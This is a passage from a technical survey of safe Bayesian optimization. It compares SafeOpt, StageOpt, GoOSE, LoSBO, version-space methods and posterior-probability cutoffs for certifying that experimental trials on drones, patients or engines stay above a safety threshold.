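- From round t* onwards, the trial x̂ with the highest lower bound satisfies f(x̂) ≥ f*_ε − ε.

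The round t* is the smallest whole number for which

t* / (β² γ) ≥ C · (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², where C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/s²)

Here |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of trials in the reachable set for ε = 0, s² is the noise variance, and β and the maximum information gain γ take their values at round t*.

The safety half follows from coverage under any selection rule. The optimality half depends on step 5. While the safe set stays the same, running the widest candidate keeps reducing the largest width, and the information gain controls how fast. Once every possible expander has a width below ε, either the next reading enlarges the safe set or the set already contains all of R̄_ε(S₀). Each enlargement adds at least one trial, so there cannot be more enlargements than reachable trials, which is why the number of reachable trials appears in the bound.

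The bound is very loose. With s² = 1, a reachable set of 100 trials and ε = 0.1, t* is at least 116,000 times β²γ, whereas the drone team ran 30 flights. A finer grid over the same range of gains also raises the bound, even though the drone is the same. The theorem shows that SafeOpt eventually comes within ε of the best reachable value, but an engineer can't use it to plan a test campaign. The algorithm does not use ε, so a more practical rule is to stop when no candidate's confidence interval is wider than the accuracy the engineer needs.

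### Why optimism alone can stall

A simpler method, which Sui and colleagues call Safe-UCB, runs GP-UCB inside the safe set, always choosing the certified trial with the highest upper bound. It is as safe as SafeOpt, but its selection rule does not favor mediocre trials at the edge of the safe set, even though testing those trials often expands the set.

Suppose that f(4) in the example were 1.2 and the third reading had shown this value. The interval at setting 4 would then run from 0.82 to 1.61, and a few more readings there would raise the lower bound above 1 and certify setting 5. SafeOpt would take those readings, but Safe-UCB would skip them because settings 2 and 3 have higher upper bounds, about 2.8, and it would settle on setting 2.

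How well an optimizer performs when restricted to the safe set depends on whether performance and safety are the same quantity. Bottero and colleagues tested this restriction with max-value entropy search, which picks the trial most informative about the best achievable value. When one random function served as both objective and safety function, the restricted optimizer did about as well as SafeOpt, because the edge of the safe set was often a promising place to look for the optimum anyway. It did very poorly when the two functions were independent.

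In *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) make optimism work by having the learner explore with random trials from the seed set before applying GP-UCB to the trials that its model certifies. They prove that the learner's average loss per round, relative to the best trial with a safety margin of ε, shrinks towards zero. But the proof requires the readings from the seed set to reduce the uncertainty at that best trial to a small fraction of ε. This can be impossible when the kernel's correlations fade over distance. In the row of eight settings, no number of readings at setting 1 would noticeably reduce the uncertainty at setting 8.

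### The experiments of 2015

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB and ordinary GP-UCB on one synthetic problem and two sets of recorded data.

The synthetic test used 100 random functions drawn from a GP on a 50 × 50 grid. The safe algorithms ran for 100 rounds from each of 100 random safe seeds per function, with L estimated from the slopes of other functions drawn from the same GP. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value than Safe-UCB, because Safe-UCB sometimes failed to expand its safe set past edge points that were only just safe. Both very rarely sampled below the threshold, whereas GP-UCB did so regularly. The test conditions were ideal because the functions came from the same prior that the learner used.

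The second test used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings with 943 users and 1,682 films. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the average of all ratings. The team built a prior from some of the users and recommended films to others for 300 rounds, choosing only films each user had already rated. For one user, they started from *Return of the Jedi*. The first four recommendations from SafeOpt and Safe-UCB all scored above the threshold, while GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. Over the whole test, the two safe algorithms very rarely made unsafe recommendations, and SafeOpt explored slightly more films than Safe-UCB.

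The medical test used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. Researchers had stimulated the rats' spinal cords through implanted electrodes and measured the response of the leg muscles. A response below a threshold counted as unsafe. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set safely. No animal received a stimulation that SafeOpt had chosen, and the team had fitted the kernel to experimental data of the same kind. The result therefore shows that SafeOpt can work with a well-matched kernel, but not how an engineer would find such a kernel before the first trial.

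### Safety functions separate from performance

SafeOpt-MC, by Berkenkamp and colleagues, adapts SafeOpt to safety functions that are separate from performance. The performance function determines the possible maximizers, and the safety functions determine the possible expanders. The learner then runs the candidate with the widest confidence interval for any of the functions. The widths may be in different units, such as metres and seconds, so the team suggests dividing each by the prior scale of its function.

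Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that their algorithm keeps both the safety and exploration guarantees of the original, but their experiments use a version without the Lipschitz constant L. They drop it because a value that is too low can let unsafe trials through, a value that is too high makes the learner overcautious, and the kernel already contains an assumption about smoothness. This version relies on the lower confidence bounds alone and is still guaranteed to be safe, but they say it is difficult to prove that the learner will explore the whole reachable set. LoSBO, covered in the next section, instead bases safety on L and does not need a norm bound.

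Dropping L can make the learner more or less cautious. In the row of eight settings, the safe set would never grow beyond the seed without L. Even with unlimited readings at setting 1, the lower bound at setting 2 would stay at about −0.47. With a length scale of three steps instead of two, the bound would rise to about 0.22, enough to certify setting 2. The length scale now controls how far readings at one setting can certify others, as L did before.

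Finding expanders also takes more computation without L. For each safe trial, the program has to add an imaginary reading at the upper bound, recompute the GP, and check whether any new trial passes.

SafeOpt-MC can also share data between operating conditions, such as different flying speeds. The kernel treats trials as similar if both their settings and their conditions are similar, so readings at one speed help certify settings at another. The guarantee requires at least one known safe setting for every condition encountered.

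### Expansion first, optimization second

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which splits the run into two stages. In the first, it evaluates only possible expanders, choosing the most uncertain one each time, until the safe set stops growing or the time for this stage runs out. In the second, it runs GP-UCB, or any other optimizer, inside the resulting set. Safe-UCB's weakness does little harm in the second stage because the expansion is already over.

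The split removes the need to compare uncertainty about safety with uncertainty about performance. It also suits cases where safety and performance need different measurements. For example, a doctor can ask a patient only whether a stimulation is comfortable in the first stage, and measure its benefit later.

In simulations with 30 sets of random functions and ten seeds for each, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. StageOpt also chose spinal stimulation patterns to improve grip in a person with tetraplegia, in 564 trials over ten weeks. It chose no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns scored above the physicians' best choice. The test involved only one patient, and the method assumes that the response to a given pattern stays the same over time. If the patient was recovering during the ten weeks, that would also have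 raised the later scores.

### Exploring only where the goal needs it

StageOpt may spend many trials mapping parts of the safe set's boundary that are irrelevant to finding the optimum. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses this with GoOSE, an add-on that makes an existing optimizer safe. GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of trials that it can certify as safe now, and an optimistic set of trials that it might still certify if f were as high as the upper bounds allow.

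The optimizer suggests a trial from the optimistic set. If the suggestion is also in the pessimistic set, the learner runs it. Otherwise GoOSE looks for uncertified trials that would help reach the suggestion, ranks them by a rule the engineer chooses, and runs the most uncertain safe trial that could certify one of the top-ranked targets. It continues until it has certified the suggestion or found that it can't do so at accuracy ε. If it can't, it removes the suggestion and the optimizer suggests another. In the row of eight settings, GoOSE would take readings to get past setting 4 only if the optimizer suggested a setting beyond it.

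In the worst case, GoOSE has to explore the whole reachable set, and its sample bound is similar to SafeOpt's. On random functions, it lost less reward on average than SafeOpt and StageOpt. Its advantage was larger with two parameters than with one, since a two-dimensional region has a longer boundary where the other methods can waste trials. These tests used a fixed multiplier of 3 and did not use L. *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025) criticizes GoOSE for scaling poorly to fine grids, because its sample bound depends on the grid spacing.

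### Choosing trials by information about safety

SafeOpt uses a wide interval as a sign that a trial is worth running, but a reading at a very uncertain trial may reveal little about the trials outside the safe set. Bottero and colleagues measure the benefit directly. For a safe trial x and any other trial z, they calculate

I(x; z) = H(z) − E[H(z) after a reading at x]

H(z) is the entropy of whether z is safe. It is highest when the model gives z an even chance of being safe, and close to zero when the model is nearly certain either way. The second term averages over the readings the model expects at x. The exploration rule picks the safe x that gives the highest I(x; z) over all z. The full algorithm, ISE-BO, also calculates how much each trial would reveal about the best achievable value, and runs the trial with the largest gain of either kind.

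ISE-BO needs neither L nor a grid, and it takes the noise at each trial into account. On random functions with two parameters, it performed about as well as SafeOpt. It did better on a test function designed so that the only route to the optimum ran just above the threshold, where SafeOpt was slow if L was too high or too low. It also did better in four and six dimensions when one half of the space was noisier than the other, because SafeOpt divided its trials about equally between the halves. However, each round requires a harder calculation, because ISE-BO has to search over x and z together. Its comparison of the two gains also works best when performance and safety have similar scales.

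### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

New methods still usually start from SafeOpt's sets of maximizers and expanders. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* keeps both sets, the intersected intervals, and the rule of running the most uncertain candidate. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* uses the same two sets. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) also keeps them but adjusts the interval widths during the run according to how often trials are unsafe.

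Castell Blasco and Bouton run SafeOpt-MC itself after loading the borrowed data, and also use it as their baseline. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) adopts StageOpt's division into stages. Its method tunes several controllers at once and is meant to avoid the computation needed to search for expanders among many candidates. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) uses GoOSE's pessimistic and optimistic sets to explore uncertain environments on the way to a goal, but replaces the Lipschitz test with the GP's own bounds.

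## Exact version spaces: ruling out only what the data contradict

The confidence sets used by SafeOpt and its successors can exclude the true function with probability up to δ. A version space excludes a function only when the data contradict it, so it always contains the true function if the assumptions about the function and the noise are correct.

### Agreement among the remaining hypotheses

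Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described the method in connection with a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The learner starts with a class H of candidate rules and eliminates those that conflict with each new example. In the terms of his later textbook, Mitchell (1997), the version space is the set of hypotheses that are consistent with all the examples:

V = { g in H : g(x) = y for every example (x, y) }

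Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned the idea into a general framework, KWIK learning. The learner receives inputs one at a time. For each, it must either predict the output to within a fixed accuracy or answer "I don't know", after which it observes the output. One inaccurate prediction makes the run a failure, and the learner may answer "I don't know" only a limited number of times. If the class is finite and observations are exact, the learner can keep the version space and predict only when all remaining hypotheses agree. Whenever it declines to predict, at least two remaining hypotheses disagree, so the observation eliminates at least one, and the learner declines at most |H| − 1 times.

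Their example is a bar where one patron starts fights and another keeps the peace. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is present without the peacemaker. With five patrons there are 20 ways to assign the two roles, so an owner who doesn't know who plays which role has to answer "I don't know" at most 19 times before predicting every evening correctly.

The guarantee holds if H contains the true function f and every observation is correct. Then f agrees with every observation and always stays in V, so the argument for confidence sets applies with δ = 0, and whatever all members of V agree on is true of f.

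Certainty can take a lot of data. Li and colleagues consider rules that require several of n yes-or-no attributes to hold at once. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may have to decline to predict a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2). *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives a worst case of 2ⁿ − 1 examples, which is over a million for n = 20, and calls the requirement of absolute certainty "excessively strong".

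Safe exploration is harder still, because a learner that doesn't know whether a trial is safe can't run it to find out. Suppose the bar owner admits only groups that are peaceful under every remaining hypothesis. At first, only an empty bar and a full one qualify. The owner already knows how those evenings will end, so holding them eliminates no hypotheses and never reveals the instigator. Safe exploration makes progress only because its readings are numbers. Even when every remaining function puts f(x) above h, the functions differ in how far above, so a reading can rule some of them out.

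### Noise

According to the course notes *Concept Learning*, the first incorrect example eliminates the true hypothesis from a version space. Hirsh (1994) extended the method to inconsistent data in *Generalizing Version Spaces*. For numerical readings, the natural repair is to count a function g as consistent with a reading y at x if the noise could have taken the value y − g(x).

This repair makes the data useless under Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise can take any value, so a reading of 2 is possible, though with negligible probability, even where the function is −50. No reading therefore rules out any function, the version space stays equal to H, and the unanimity rule never permits anything beyond the seed set.

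If the noise never exceeds a known limit E, readings eliminate functions again:

V = { g in H : |y_s − g(x_s)| ≤ E for every past trial s }

Control engineers call this approach set-membership identification. Novara and Milanese (2014), in *Control of nonlinear systems*, define such a set for functions with a given Lipschitz constant and call it the feasible function set.

How much the set shrinks depends on how closely E matches the real noise. After repeated readings at one trial, f(x) must lie between the highest reading minus E and the lowest reading plus E. If the noise is uniform between −E and E, the lower limit falls short of f(x) by 2E/(n + 1) on average after n readings. This gap shrinks faster than the error of an average, which falls in proportion to 1/√n. But if the real noise never exceeds E/2, the gap stays at least E/2 however many readings are taken.

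A coin toss is an extreme case. Each reading is 0 or 1, and once both have occurred, no further tosses can rule out any probability of heads strictly between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues therefore allow a failure probability δ for noisy observations. Their formula gives (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) as the number of tosses needed to estimate the probability of heads to within ε, which is 185 tosses for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

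Confidence sets make the same trade-off by discarding functions that fit the data only if the noise followed a very improbable pattern. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (2026) extends set-membership identification to unbounded noise by bounding the sample covariance instead of each noise value.

Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener applied a similar idea to selective classification, where a classifier may decline to label an input. With noise-free data, their classifier labels an input only if all hypotheses consistent with the training data agree on the label. For noisy data, they require agreement among all hypotheses whose training error is close to the lowest.

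### LoSBO: safety from a slope limit and a noise limit

SafeOpt's confidence sets need a norm bound, which is difficult to obtain in practice. Fiedler and colleagues therefore developed Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO, whose safety depends only on a Lipschitz constant L, a noise limit E and a safe seed set. After a reading y_t at trial x_t, the new safe set is

S_(t+1) = S_t ∪ { x : y_t − E − L · d(x_t, x) ≥ h }

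The rest of SafeOpt stays the same, including the GP and the rule for choosing among certified trials.

The proof takes one line. If x is newly certified, then

f(x) ≥ f(x_t) − L · d(x_t, x) ≥ y_t − E − L · d(x_t, x) ≥ h

The first step uses the Lipschitz constant, the second uses the noise limit, and the third is the test. The seeds are safe by assumption, so by induction every trial in every safe set is certain to be safe.

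The proof does not use μ, σ or β. The GP affects only which certified trial the learner runs next, so a bad kernel or an arbitrary β can waste trials but cannot make one unsafe. An engineer can even adjust β during a run, whereas in SafeOpt this would change which trials count as safe.

The proof also works under weaker assumptions. The noise limit may vary with the trial and over time, and it may differ for positive and negative errors. Only readings that are too high threaten safety. A curve that limits how far f may fall over each distance can also replace the straight-sided cone.

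Fiedler and colleagues recommend considering an E twice the actual noise limit. With the actual limit, the learner may run a trial where f is barely above h and get a reading below h. The trial is safe, but the operator sees an apparent violation and may stop the machine. Doubling E prevents such false alarms but slows exploration. In the row of eight settings from the previous section, suppose the noise never exceeds 0.5. With E = 0.5, a reading of 1.6 at the first setting certifies the second. With E = 1, the learner must repeat the first setting until noise raises a reading to 2.

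In simulations, Fiedler and colleagues compared LoSBO with a version of SafeOpt that used a valid multiplier and the correct norm bound. They generated 100 functions with norm 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function. Neither algorithm made an unsafe trial. SafeOpt failed to get started in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 0.02 per cent for LoSBO. The setting that looked best at the end of a run had, on average, 82 per cent of the highest possible margin above the threshold with SafeOpt and 91 per cent with LoSBO. The difference makes sense because a norm bound of 10 forces SafeOpt to use a multiplier above 10, whereas LoSBO explored with β = 2. But the team calculated L from the true functions, adding a margin of 10 per cent, and kept the noise within a known limit, neither of which an engineer can do with a real machine.

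Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, and say that practitioners must judge the assumptions case by case. LoSBO also lacks a proof that it explores the whole reachable set. SafeOpt's proof does not apply to LoSBO, because it relies on the GP's shrinking intervals to enlarge the safe set.

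LoSBO uses each reading to certify a ball around its trial as safe, with radius (y_t − E − h)/L, provided this is not negative. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB searches each ball separately for the point with the highest upper bound. It therefore avoids the grid that SafeOpt needs and can handle more parameters. The team tested it with up to ten. On functions of one parameter, it did only slightly worse than LoSBO.

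### Why the cone test is the unanimity rule

LoSBO checks a few cones and never constructs a version space, yet it applies the unanimity rule exactly. Take the upper edge of all the cones together, which is the *lower envelope* of the functions that remain possible:

ℓ(x) = max over past trials s of [ y_s − E − L · d(x, x_s) ]

Every function in the version space, including the true one, lies on or above every cone. If ℓ itself belongs to the version space, then ℓ(x) is the lowest value any function in it takes at x, so checking ℓ is the same as checking all of them.

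The function ℓ belongs to the version space if it has Lipschitz constant L and lies within E of every reading. It meets the first condition because it is the maximum of cones with slope L, and taking a maximum preserves the Lipschitz constant. At a past trial x_t, the cone from that trial ensures that ℓ(x_t) ≥ y_t − E. Since ℓ never exceeds f, we also have ℓ(x_t) ≤ f(x_t) ≤ y_t + E, so ℓ lies within E of every reading.

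A more permissive test would allow a trial at an input where ℓ is below h, even though the data do not rule out ℓ as the true function. LoSBO therefore certifies every input that can be shown to be safe from L, E and the readings. The seeds do not change this, because knowing only that f is at least h at a seed adds a cone with its tip at h, which certifies only the seed itself.

To certify more, the learner needs a smaller class of functions. In the one-observation example, a norm bound of 2 certified a distance of 0.536, against 0.5 for the cone, whose slope of 2 comes from the inequality

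|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ 2√(2 − 2k(x, x′)) ≤ 2|x − x′|

The cone has a sharp tip, but every function with a finite norm under this kernel is smooth. So the norm bound excludes the cone and every other function that falls as abruptly.

### The tightest bound for smooth functions

For functions with a norm bound, the lowest value that any remaining function takes at x is the solution of an optimization problem:

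minimize g(x) over all functions g with ‖g‖ ≤ B and |y_s − g(x_s)| ≤ E for every past trial s

This is a search over infinitely many dimensions, but Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, show that the solution has the familiar form μ(x) − βσ(x). They give each reading its own positive number λ_s in place of a single noise variance. If **Λ** is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, the GP formulas use **K** + **Λ**, and the multiplier is

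β² = B² + Σ E²/λ_s − **y**ᵀ(**K** + **Λ**)⁻¹**y**

The bound is valid for any choice of the λ_s. To see why, take any function g in the version space. Its squared norm is at most B² and its squared error at each reading is at most E², so

‖g‖² + Σ (y_s − g(x_s))²/λ_s ≤ B² + Σ E²/λ_s

Completing the square turns the left side into D(g)² + **y**ᵀ(**K** + **Λ**)⁻¹**y**, where D is the distance from the posterior mean that defined the confidence ellipsoid, with each reading now weighted by 1/λ_s. So D(g) ≤ β, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the band as before.

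The last step is to choose the λ_s that give the highest lower bound at x. Lahr and colleagues use duality, a standard tool of optimization theory, to prove that the best choice makes this bound equal the true minimum, or that the bound approaches the minimum in a limit if no finite choice is best. The λ_s are thus no longer estimates of the noise. A large λ_s means that the corresponding reading hardly matters for the value at x, and the best choice can differ from one x to the next. A computer can search for the best λ_s by gradient methods and stop at any time, since every intermediate bound is valid.

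Suppose there is a single reading of 1, its error is at most 0.1, and B = 2. Setting λ to 0.01, the square of the noise limit, certifies a distance of 0.459. Setting it to 0.0225 certifies 0.476, the largest distance these assumptions allow.

The method also covers functions with several outputs and noise limits that depend on direction. Lahr and colleagues tested this on a simulated problem inspired by quadrotors, in which the method had to learn how a drone's acceleration depends on its tilt angle while wind disturbs the measurements. The limit on the wind was eight times as large horizontally as vertically. Since the sensors tilt with the drone, the limit on each sensor's error changed with the angle.

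The table compares several bounds with the optimal one. The gap is the average difference from the optimal bound, scaled by the uncertainty before any data, so 0 is ideal.

| Method | Gap, 100 measurements | Time | Gap, 1,000 measurements | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution, directional wind limit | 0.00 | 0.66 s | 0.00 | 303 s |
| Gradient search, directional wind limit | 0.00 | 1.5 s | 0.15 | 5.1 s |
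| Exact solution, one limit for all directions | 0.22 | 0.19 s | 0.19 | 34 s |
| Earlier closed-form bound, one limit for all directions | 0.70 | 0.01 s | 0.71 | 0.05 s |

At its worst point, the earlier closed-form bound was looser than the bound before any data. The gradient search ran for only 100 steps, too few for 1,000 measurements. The team drew the function at random with a known norm, so the test measures the bounds' tightness and computation time but not whether an engineer could find the right B.

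### Biased and correlated noise

Lahr and colleagues argue that the usual probabilistic bounds assume too much about the noise. The bounds require errors that average zero given everything that happened before, and wind that blows from one side for a whole flight violates this. They also hold only for a data set that keeps growing, so the learner cannot discard readings to save computation. A version space avoids both problems because it allows any pattern of errors within the limit, and dropping a reading only makes the set larger.

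A small bias can make a confidence band exclude the true value. Suppose f(0) = 1 but the sensor always shows 1.1. The error never exceeds 0.1, so the version space keeps every value from 1.0 to 1.2. Abbasi-Yadkori's band, with B = 2, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, is computed as if the readings were independent evidence, so it narrows around 1.1. After 34 readings, its lower edge is above the true value. A learner that relied on it would overestimate the safety margin from then on.

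But an engineer can sometimes verify that the errors are independent and average zero, for example by repeating a safe trial many times against an accurate reference instrument. Assuming only a limit on the size of the errors then gives up the advantage that probabilistic bands had with many readings in the 2025 comparison by Lahr and colleagues.

### Wrong limits and empty sets

If L or E is too small, the version space can exclude the true function. The guarantee is then no longer certain, and the method provides no failure probability.

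Setting E too low can permanently add unsafe trials to LoSBO's safe set. Suppose an engineer sets E to three standard deviations of noise that is actually Gaussian. The chance that at least one reading is too high by more than E is about 4 per cent in 30 readings and 74 per cent in 1,000. Such a reading can certify unsafe trials if f falls steeply nearby, and LoSBO never removes a trial from its safe set. For a run of fixed length, the engineer can choose E so that the chance of any such reading is at most δ, which gives LoSBO the same kind of guarantee as a confidence set. With 30 independent readings and δ = 0.05, about 2.9 standard deviations is enough.

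Data can sometimes expose a wrong assumption. As Novara and Milanese explain, the only possible check is whether any function in the class still fits the readings. If none does, the version space is empty and at least one assumption is false. For a Lipschitz class, this happens when two readings differ by more than the assumptions allow:

|y_s − y_t| > 2E + L · d(x_s, x_t)

Novara and Milanese also use the check to estimate L. They find the smallest value the data do not contradict and take a slightly larger one. *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (2019) estimates the noise limit in a similar way. Neither estimate is suitable for setting up a safe learner, because the function may be much steeper where nobody has measured and, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, collecting the data already requires safe trials.

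The warning can also come too late. Suppose the engineer assumes L = 2 and the readings are exact. The true function equals 1 from 0 to 0.3 and then falls with a slope of 6. A reading at 0 certifies every trial up to 0.5. If the learner goes straight to 0.5, it reads −0.2, a drop of 1.2 where the assumptions allow at most 1. The version space is now empty, but the learner has already run an unsafe trial. If it had tried 0.3 and then 0.4, it would have read 1 and 0.4, a drop of 0.6 where the assumptions allow at most 0.2, and both trials would have been safe. With shorter steps, the data can contradict L before f crosses the threshold.

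When readings are exact, an unsafe result at a certified trial always empties the version space, because every function in it was safe there. When readings are noisy, only a reading below h − E is certain to empty it.

The kernel bound of Lahr and colleagues can also show that the assumptions conflict with the data. If β² is negative for any choice of the λ_s, no function with norm at most B fits the data. For an exact reading of 1, for example, B = 0.8 gives β² = 0.64 − 1, which rules out a norm of at most 0.8. But B = 1.5 passes the check even if the true norm is 5. Abbasi-Yadkori's multiplier does not provide such a check because its formula does not use the readings. SafeOpt intersects its intervals, so it can still detect a problem if the intervals for some trial have no value in common. Unlike an empty version space, this does not prove that an assumption is false, because it can happen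 with probability up to δ even when the assumptions are correct.

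## Posterior mass cutoffs: acting when safety is probable enough

The unanimity rule forbids a trial if even one remaining function makes it unsafe, however far-fetched that function is. A posterior mass cutoff takes into account how probable the functions are. It allows a trial x when

P( f(x) ≥ h | data ) ≥ 1 − α

The probability comes from the learner's posterior, and α is the risk the engineer accepts for one trial. Under a GP, f(x) has a Gaussian posterior with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), so the rule becomes

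μ(x) − zσ(x) ≥ h

Here z is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability α, so z = 1.645 when α = 5 per cent. The test has the same form as the confidence-band test, with z in place of β, so the same program can run either rule. For example, a learner with a fixed multiplier of 2 applies a 97.7 per cent cutoff, whether or not its programmer intended one.

In the earlier example with one exact reading of 1 at zero and a threshold of 0, the cutoffs certify these distances:

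| Rule | Multiplier | Certified distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent cutoff | 1.645 | 0.561 |
| Norm bound B = 2 | 1.73 | 0.536 |
| 99 per cent cutoff | 2.33 | 0.412 |
| 99.9 per cent cutoff | 3.09 | 0.316 |

A 50 per cent cutoff would certify every point on the line as safe, because the posterior mean is positive everywhere. At a distance of 3 from the reading, the reading has almost no influence, and the posterior probability of safety is 50.4 per cent, barely above the prior's 50 per cent.

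### Cutoffs for engines and pumps

Many methods with such a cutoff come from active learning, which aims to model a system accurately rather than find its best setting. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) developed a method with combustion engines and gas turbines in mind. The method uses a GP classifier to separate safe inputs from unsafe ones and an entropy criterion to choose informative measurements. They proved an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested the method on the task of holding up an inverted pendulum.

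*Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) applies a cutoff to whole stretches of an experiment. The learner plans a short ramp of inputs and accepts it if the posterior probability that every point on the ramp is safe exceeds 1 − α. Limiting the risk to 5 per cent separately at each of five points would be weaker, because the risk for the whole ramp could then reach 25 per cent.

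The joint probability has no simple formula, so the learner estimates it, for example by drawing random samples from the posterior. Sampling error can make the estimated probability that a ramp is safe higher than the actual probability under the model. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) limits the probability that this error leads the learner to accept a ramp.

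### Risk per trial and risk per run

A cutoff limits the risk of each trial separately. If each of 100 trials had a failure probability equal to the limit, α = 0.05, and failures were independent, a run would contain five unsafe trials on average, and 99.4 per cent of runs would contain at least one. Trials deep inside the safe set carry much less risk than α, but enlarging the set requires many trials near its edge.

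To keep the risk of a run of N trials below δ, Zimmer and colleagues set α = δ/N. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are not independent. For δ = 0.05, the multiplier z rises to 2.94 for 30 trials and 3.29 for 100. In the one-observation example, z = 3.29 reduces the certified distance from 0.561 to 0.297. *Failure-averse Active Learning for Physics-constrained Systems* (2021) also bounds the risk of a run by adding up the separate risks, which need not be equal, so an engineer could allow more risk in the most promising trials.

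The sum has one term for each trial the learner runs. A frequentist confidence band needs to cover every trial the learner could have run, because noise can lead the learner to settings that only look safe. A correct posterior already allows for this effect, because an accurate prior pulls unusually high readings back down. A trial with a 95 per cent posterior probability of safety is then safe 95 per cent of the time, however the learner picked it. This guarantee no longer holds if the prior is wrong.

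The theorem of Zimmer and colleagues therefore assumes that the first safe trajectories are enough to make the GP's uncertainty estimates correct. They tested the method on a high-pressure fuel injection system, where pressures above 18 megapascals were unsafe. The learner started with 25 ramps around a point that an expert had chosen, then planned 250 more. For δ = 0.05, the theorem would require α = 0.0002. In their comparison with random exploration, they used an α of at least 0.5, so the learner could accept a ramp that was about as likely to be unsafe as safe under its model. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for such a run, but the choice was still workable because the system interrupts a ramp when the pressure exceeds the limit.

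Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, limit the share of unsafe trials without assuming that the posterior is correct. Their learner raises its multiplier after an unsafe trial and lowers it after a safe one. If too many failures accumulate, the multiplier becomes infinite and the learner can choose only from the seed set. With exact safety readings, the share of unsafe trials in the run stays within the chosen limit for any safety function. The limit must be above zero, and the system must survive the unsafe trials for the learner to adjust.

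### Averaging over functions

SafeOpt's failure probability describes repeated sessions on the same drone, with new noise each time. A posterior probability describes a population of drones whose safety functions are distributed according to the prior, restricted to those that would have produced the readings so far.

Srinivas and colleagues also proved a uniform bound of this second kind. If f is a random draw from the GP prior and the learner chooses from a finite set of |D| possible trials, the multiplier

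β = √( 2 ln( |D| t² π² / 6δ ) )

gives a band that contains f at every trial and every time with probability at least 1 − δ. Given the readings before trial t, f(x) is Gaussian, so the chance that it lies more than β standard deviations from its mean is at most exp(−β²/2). With the multiplier above, this equals 6δ/(π² t² |D|). Adding up over all |D| trials leaves 6δ/(π² t²). Adding up over all t leaves δ, because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6.

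For 1,000 possible trials, t = 10 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is about 5.5. For the drone's 10,000 combinations of gains at the thirtieth flight, it is 6.2. The formula contains neither a norm bound nor the information gain. A second theorem covers continuous ranges of settings, but only for sufficiently smooth kernels. A Matérn kernel must have smoothness ν above 2, which excludes the drone's kernel (ν = 3/2).

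An engineer who trusts the prior and needs only the learner's own trials to be safe can use a narrower band. For N = 10 trials at δ = 0.05, setting α = δ/N gives a multiplier of 2.6. The wider band is useful when the guarantee must cover all certified settings at once, for instance when the engineer will hand the whole safe set to the machine's operators.

The multiplier of 5.5 is close to the 5.2 that Abbasi-Yadkori's formula gave in the earlier numerical example with B = 2, but the guarantees are different. In the one-observation example, the safety function could have norm 2 and equal 1 at zero and −0.045 at a distance of 0.561. A machine with this function gives the same exact reading at zero in every session, so the 95 per cent cutoff always certifies the unsafe setting at 0.561, and the test there always fails. Among all machines drawn from the prior that give a reading of 1, the test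 at that setting fails on 5 per cent.

A frequentist guarantee with B = 2 covers this machine and every other machine with norm at most 2. It does not cover machines with larger norms or estimate how common they are. Srinivas and colleagues point out that neither kind of theorem implies the other.

### Why the norm ball has probability zero

For the usual kernels on a continuous range of inputs, the set of functions with norm at most B has posterior probability zero, however large B is, so the two approaches do not even roughly agree.

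The reason lies in a standard expansion of a GP, which Kanagawa and colleagues explain in detail. A draw from a zero-mean GP has the form

f = Σ Z_i √λ_i φ_i

where the φ_i are fixed component functions, the λ_i are positive numbers that shrink towards zero, and the Z_i are independent standard Gaussian variables. The squared RKHS norm of such a function is the sum of the Z_i². Each term averages 1, so with infinitely many components the sum is infinite with probability one. The prior probability that the norm is at most B is therefore zero for every B. Conditioning on noisy readings only reweights the functions, so the posterior probability is zero too.

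Michael Driscoll proved a more general result in 1973: under suitable conditions, the draws from a GP lie in a given RKHS with probability either zero or one. *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (2026) extends this result to a broader class of function spaces. For Matérn kernels, the functions in the RKHS are smoother than the draws by d/2 derivatives, where d is the number of parameters, so the gap is one derivative for the drone's two gains.

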